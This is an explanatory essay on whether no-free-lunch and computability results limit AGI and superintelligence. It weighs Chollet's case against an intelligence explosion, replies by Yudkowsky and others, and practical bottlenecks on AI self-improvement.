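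van Rooij and colleagues say that perfect data and a low standard of success make Dr Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they simplified the problem in some ways without ruling out that they made it harder in others. Their proof is about learning from arbitrary data, and they haven't shown that this is never harder than learning from human data. The textbook no free lunch theorem leaves a similar gap, since a learner that fails on some task need not fail on the one we care about.

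The intractability proof adds to the no free lunch theorems by showing that even when the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance come from a small program, and we have as many examples as we like, finding the program can take too long. Modern cryptography relies on the same difficulty, since a short program with a secret key can make an orderly message look like noise. So a reply that the world follows simple rules works only if learners can find those rules in a reasonable time.

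Someone might try to repair the proof by noting that people can encrypt messages, so human behaviour includes data that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data include neither the steps nor the secret key, another person couldn't predict the results either.

Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. Every child learns to behave like other people within a few years, which is evidence that at least one kind of learner can learn human behaviour. Children begin with a bias that evolution supplied, and engineers may never find one as good. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that engineers will, and agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

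### General-purpose computers and waterproof watches

The consistency test would also rule out the term "general-purpose computer". Alan Turing proved that there are functions no computer can compute, and every real machine has limited memory. Specialised hardware is also often more efficient. For example, a chip built only to mine Bitcoin does so far more efficiently than a laptop. The term is still useful because a laptop can do a new task with new software, whereas a Bitcoin chip would need a new design.

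But general-purpose computers have a precise kind of generality that learners lack. With enough memory and time, each can run any other's programs, so they can all compute the same functions, and nobody has to decide how much each function counts. Putnam's and Belot's results show that no program is universal for learning in the same way. "AGI" therefore needs a stated range of tasks more than "general-purpose computer" does.

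The term AGI is like "waterproof", which is coherent but incomplete without a stated limit. No watch can withstand unlimited pressure, so manufacturers state a depth, such as 50 metres, and a diver needs to know it to use the watch safely. A range of tasks is harder to state than a depth, though. A watch that survives at 100 metres will also survive at 50, while a system that meets one definition of AGI may fail another that is no more demanding overall. A contract or law that refers to AGI therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

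## Do the theorems put a limit on superintelligence?

Defining AGI by a stated range of tasks leaves open how far a machine could surpass people. *Superintelligence* usually means a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers expect one to come from an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Chollet's 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" argues against this, and the central step of its argument relies on the no free lunch theorem.

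### The octopus and the chimpanzee

In his essay, Chollet argues that because no method beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He says an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a person at the problem of being human, which includes having a human body, surroundings and upbringing. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and says that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to society. He concludes that improving a brain on its own can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt can't make a factory arbitrarily productive. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI goes through the essay passage by passage.

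The theorem implies that a learner needs a bias that suits its surroundings, but it doesn't imply that those surroundings must be narrow. For example, predicting what any simple process will do next is a specific problem, but it covers much of science.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem applies to chimpanzees as much as to humans, and that both depend on a body and an upbringing, yet only humans build rockets. Our world is orderly enough for one species to outdo another across a huge range of problems, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't outdo us in the same way.

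This refutes the inference from the theorem, but a large gap in intelligence below us is weak evidence of a large gap above us. As Chollet says, part of the gap comes from culture, since a person who grew up alone wouldn't build a rocket either. But culture can't explain all of it, because chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes never learned a language the way children do.

Yudkowsky returns to coins to think about the octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 0.73 but can learn. If the coin really lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the second rule's estimate falls to about 0.13 after a thousand flips and below 0.08 after ten thousand. A bad starting point therefore takes experience to correct. Yudkowsky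 objects that Chollet goes from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that progress must be slow", which the theorem doesn't support.

His example of fast learning is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go is unusually easy to practise, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules always determine who won. A scientist who wants to know whether a drug works has to wait to see how patients respond.

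### Chollet's other premises

Most of the essay's remaining premises don't need the theorem. One is that people with very high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agrees that intelligence alone rarely brings influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and later worked as a clerk. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are too similar for us to learn from them what a very different brain could do. Evolution can't easily give a lone genius complex new machinery, because if an ability needed ten inherited parts, and half the population had each part, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Barak adds that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than ours.

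Chollet also argues that only civilisation as a whole can build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky points to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Many brains clearly don't add up to one big brain in chess, but thousands of people can make a computer chip by each doing a separate part of the work.

The claim about progress is harder to judge. Chollet says that science advances at a steady, linear pace even though each discovery helps with the next. Barak thinks it has been accelerating. Yudkowsky broadly accepts the claim for recent decades, but notes that the world economy has grown exponentially. Science could advance linearly while the economy grows exponentially if a richer world pays for more and more researchers and each of them discovers less. That would be a serious reason, independent of the theorem, to expect self-improvement to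 slow down.

### Losses on tasks that never occur

The essay "profoundly annoyed" Aaronson, who called the theorem a trivial statement about random problems. A small example shows how a system can do no better than any other on average over all possible tasks and still outperform humans on actual ones.

Suppose a chimpanzee, a person and a machine must judge whether three unfamiliar kinds of berry are safe (S) or poisonous (P). The chimpanzee expects only the first kind to be safe, the person the first two, and the machine all three. In every real forest the second and third kinds are safe, while the first is safe in some forests and poisonous in others. The table shows how many kinds each of them judges correctly.

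| Truth about the three kinds | Occurs? | Machine (SSS) | Person (SSP) | Chimpanzee (SPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | Yes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PSS | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SSP | Never | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| SPS | Never | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| SPP | Never | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PSP | Never | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PPS | Never | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PPP | Never | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In both real forests, the machine makes more correct judgements than the person, and the person makes more than the chimpanzee. Their totals are equal because the order reverses across the six imaginary forests, where the machine makes 7 correct judgements, the person 9 and the chimpanzee 11.

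With more cases, the extra error that offsets a machine's advantage can become too small to notice. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to label 1,000 unseen cases as safe or poisonous. Suppose people encounter 10³⁰ of these labellings, far more than one for every second of every human life so far. A machine could be right on all of them and people wrong on all of them, and its average error on the remaining labellings would have to be higher than theirs by only about one part in 10²⁷¹.

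None of this proves that anyone can build such a machine. Even if someone did, it may still face some of the tasks it does poorly on if an opponent creates them, as in Putnam's construction and OpenAI Five's defeats.

Chollet has since suggested a different limit, in a post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in learning skills, and in the post he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where there is eventually little left to gain. This is true of predicting a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, since nobody who has only the earlier flips to go on can expect to be right more often than that. But people turned out to be far from the limit in Go, and nobody knows how far they are from it in biology. A limit on what a mind can learn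 from each observation also doesn't limit how many observations it can collect or how fast it can think.

### Can a system certify its own generality?

Majumdar argues that no system can certify that it is an AGI, even under a definition that specifies the tasks and the budget. His proof relies on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

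To see why, suppose we had a perfect checker for AGI. We could take any program *P* and write a new program that first runs *P* and then behaves like a known AGI. If *P* stops, the new program is an AGI. If *P* runs forever, the new program never does anything else, so it is not an AGI. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether *P* stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, we could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

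Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on a system certifying its own generality or its successor's. But Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for *all* programs. A checker that could return "yes", "no" or "don't know" need never be wrong. Programmers have also proved important facts about particular programs. For example, CompCert, which translates programs from the language C, comes with a computer-checked proof that its translations are correct. A self-improving system could similarly limit itself to successors that it can prove have the properties it needs. This would be very hard in practice, because nobody has a comparable proof that a large neural network is competent at real-world tasks.

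Applying Rice's theorem to Majumdar's definition also leaves a gap, because the proof above uses programs that may run forever, whereas his definition limits the time each agent can take. If every task ends within an hour, a checker can run the agent for an hour and observe the result. Even if the list of tasks were endless, a checker that knew how likely each task was could test enough of them to cover 99.9 per cent of the probability. It could then calculate the success rate to within 0.1 percentage points, although this might take far longer than the agent's own time limit.

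Sampling takes much less work. If a system passes 3,000 tasks drawn independently from the stated distribution, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at most about one in a thousand. Majumdar also proves that no finite sample can settle whether a system meets the definition for every possible distribution at once. His proof adds a task that the system fails and that comes up more often than the definition allows. But if the definition allows a 5 per cent failure rate and this task comes up 6 per cent of the time, only about two in a thousand samples of 100 tasks will miss it. Sampling can easily distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but it can't reliably distinguish a rate just below 5 per cent from one just above it.

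Self-improvement doesn't require a certificate of generality. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version replaced the old one if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. A version that was no stronger would have passed only about one time in fifty. Majumdar accepts that systems can improve through such tests. Rare but serious faults are a greater worry, because tests can miss them. If each new version had a one in a thousand chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one in 1,000 versions would be 63 per cent.

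### What could slow self-improvement

The practical limits on self-improvement are an empirical question that the no free lunch theorems can't settle. For example, the textbook theorem proves that some tasks require enormous amounts of data, but not that designing AI is one of them.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not prevent it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that others expect significant delays to forecasts of an explosion in under a year.

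Another limit comes from the parts of research that don't speed up. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work continues at its old speed, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the slowest step as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the code. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. This implies that about 2 per cent of the work would stay at its old speed. If 20 per cent did, progress would be only about five times faster.

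Experiments also take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Suppose every generation doubles some measure of ability. If each takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and ability rises without limit within that time. The paper proves that unlimited growth in a finite time requires the time per generation to approach zero rapidly. If every generation needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year.

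In an intermediate case, successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, so 82 of them fit into the first five years. Ability then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

Returns on effort may also diminish. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. How much that matters depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction in the development process will make progress look more linear than exponential. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because its trends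 show no flattening so far. That is weak evidence, because an S-shaped curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90 per cent of its original exponential rate.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so we have to rely on the companies' internal records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

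OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate to AI agents, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also said that most of the key ideas behind its recent models still came from people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) says that figures on the share of tasks that agents complete don't by themselves show that science is progressing faster.

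Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The share also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, though Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.
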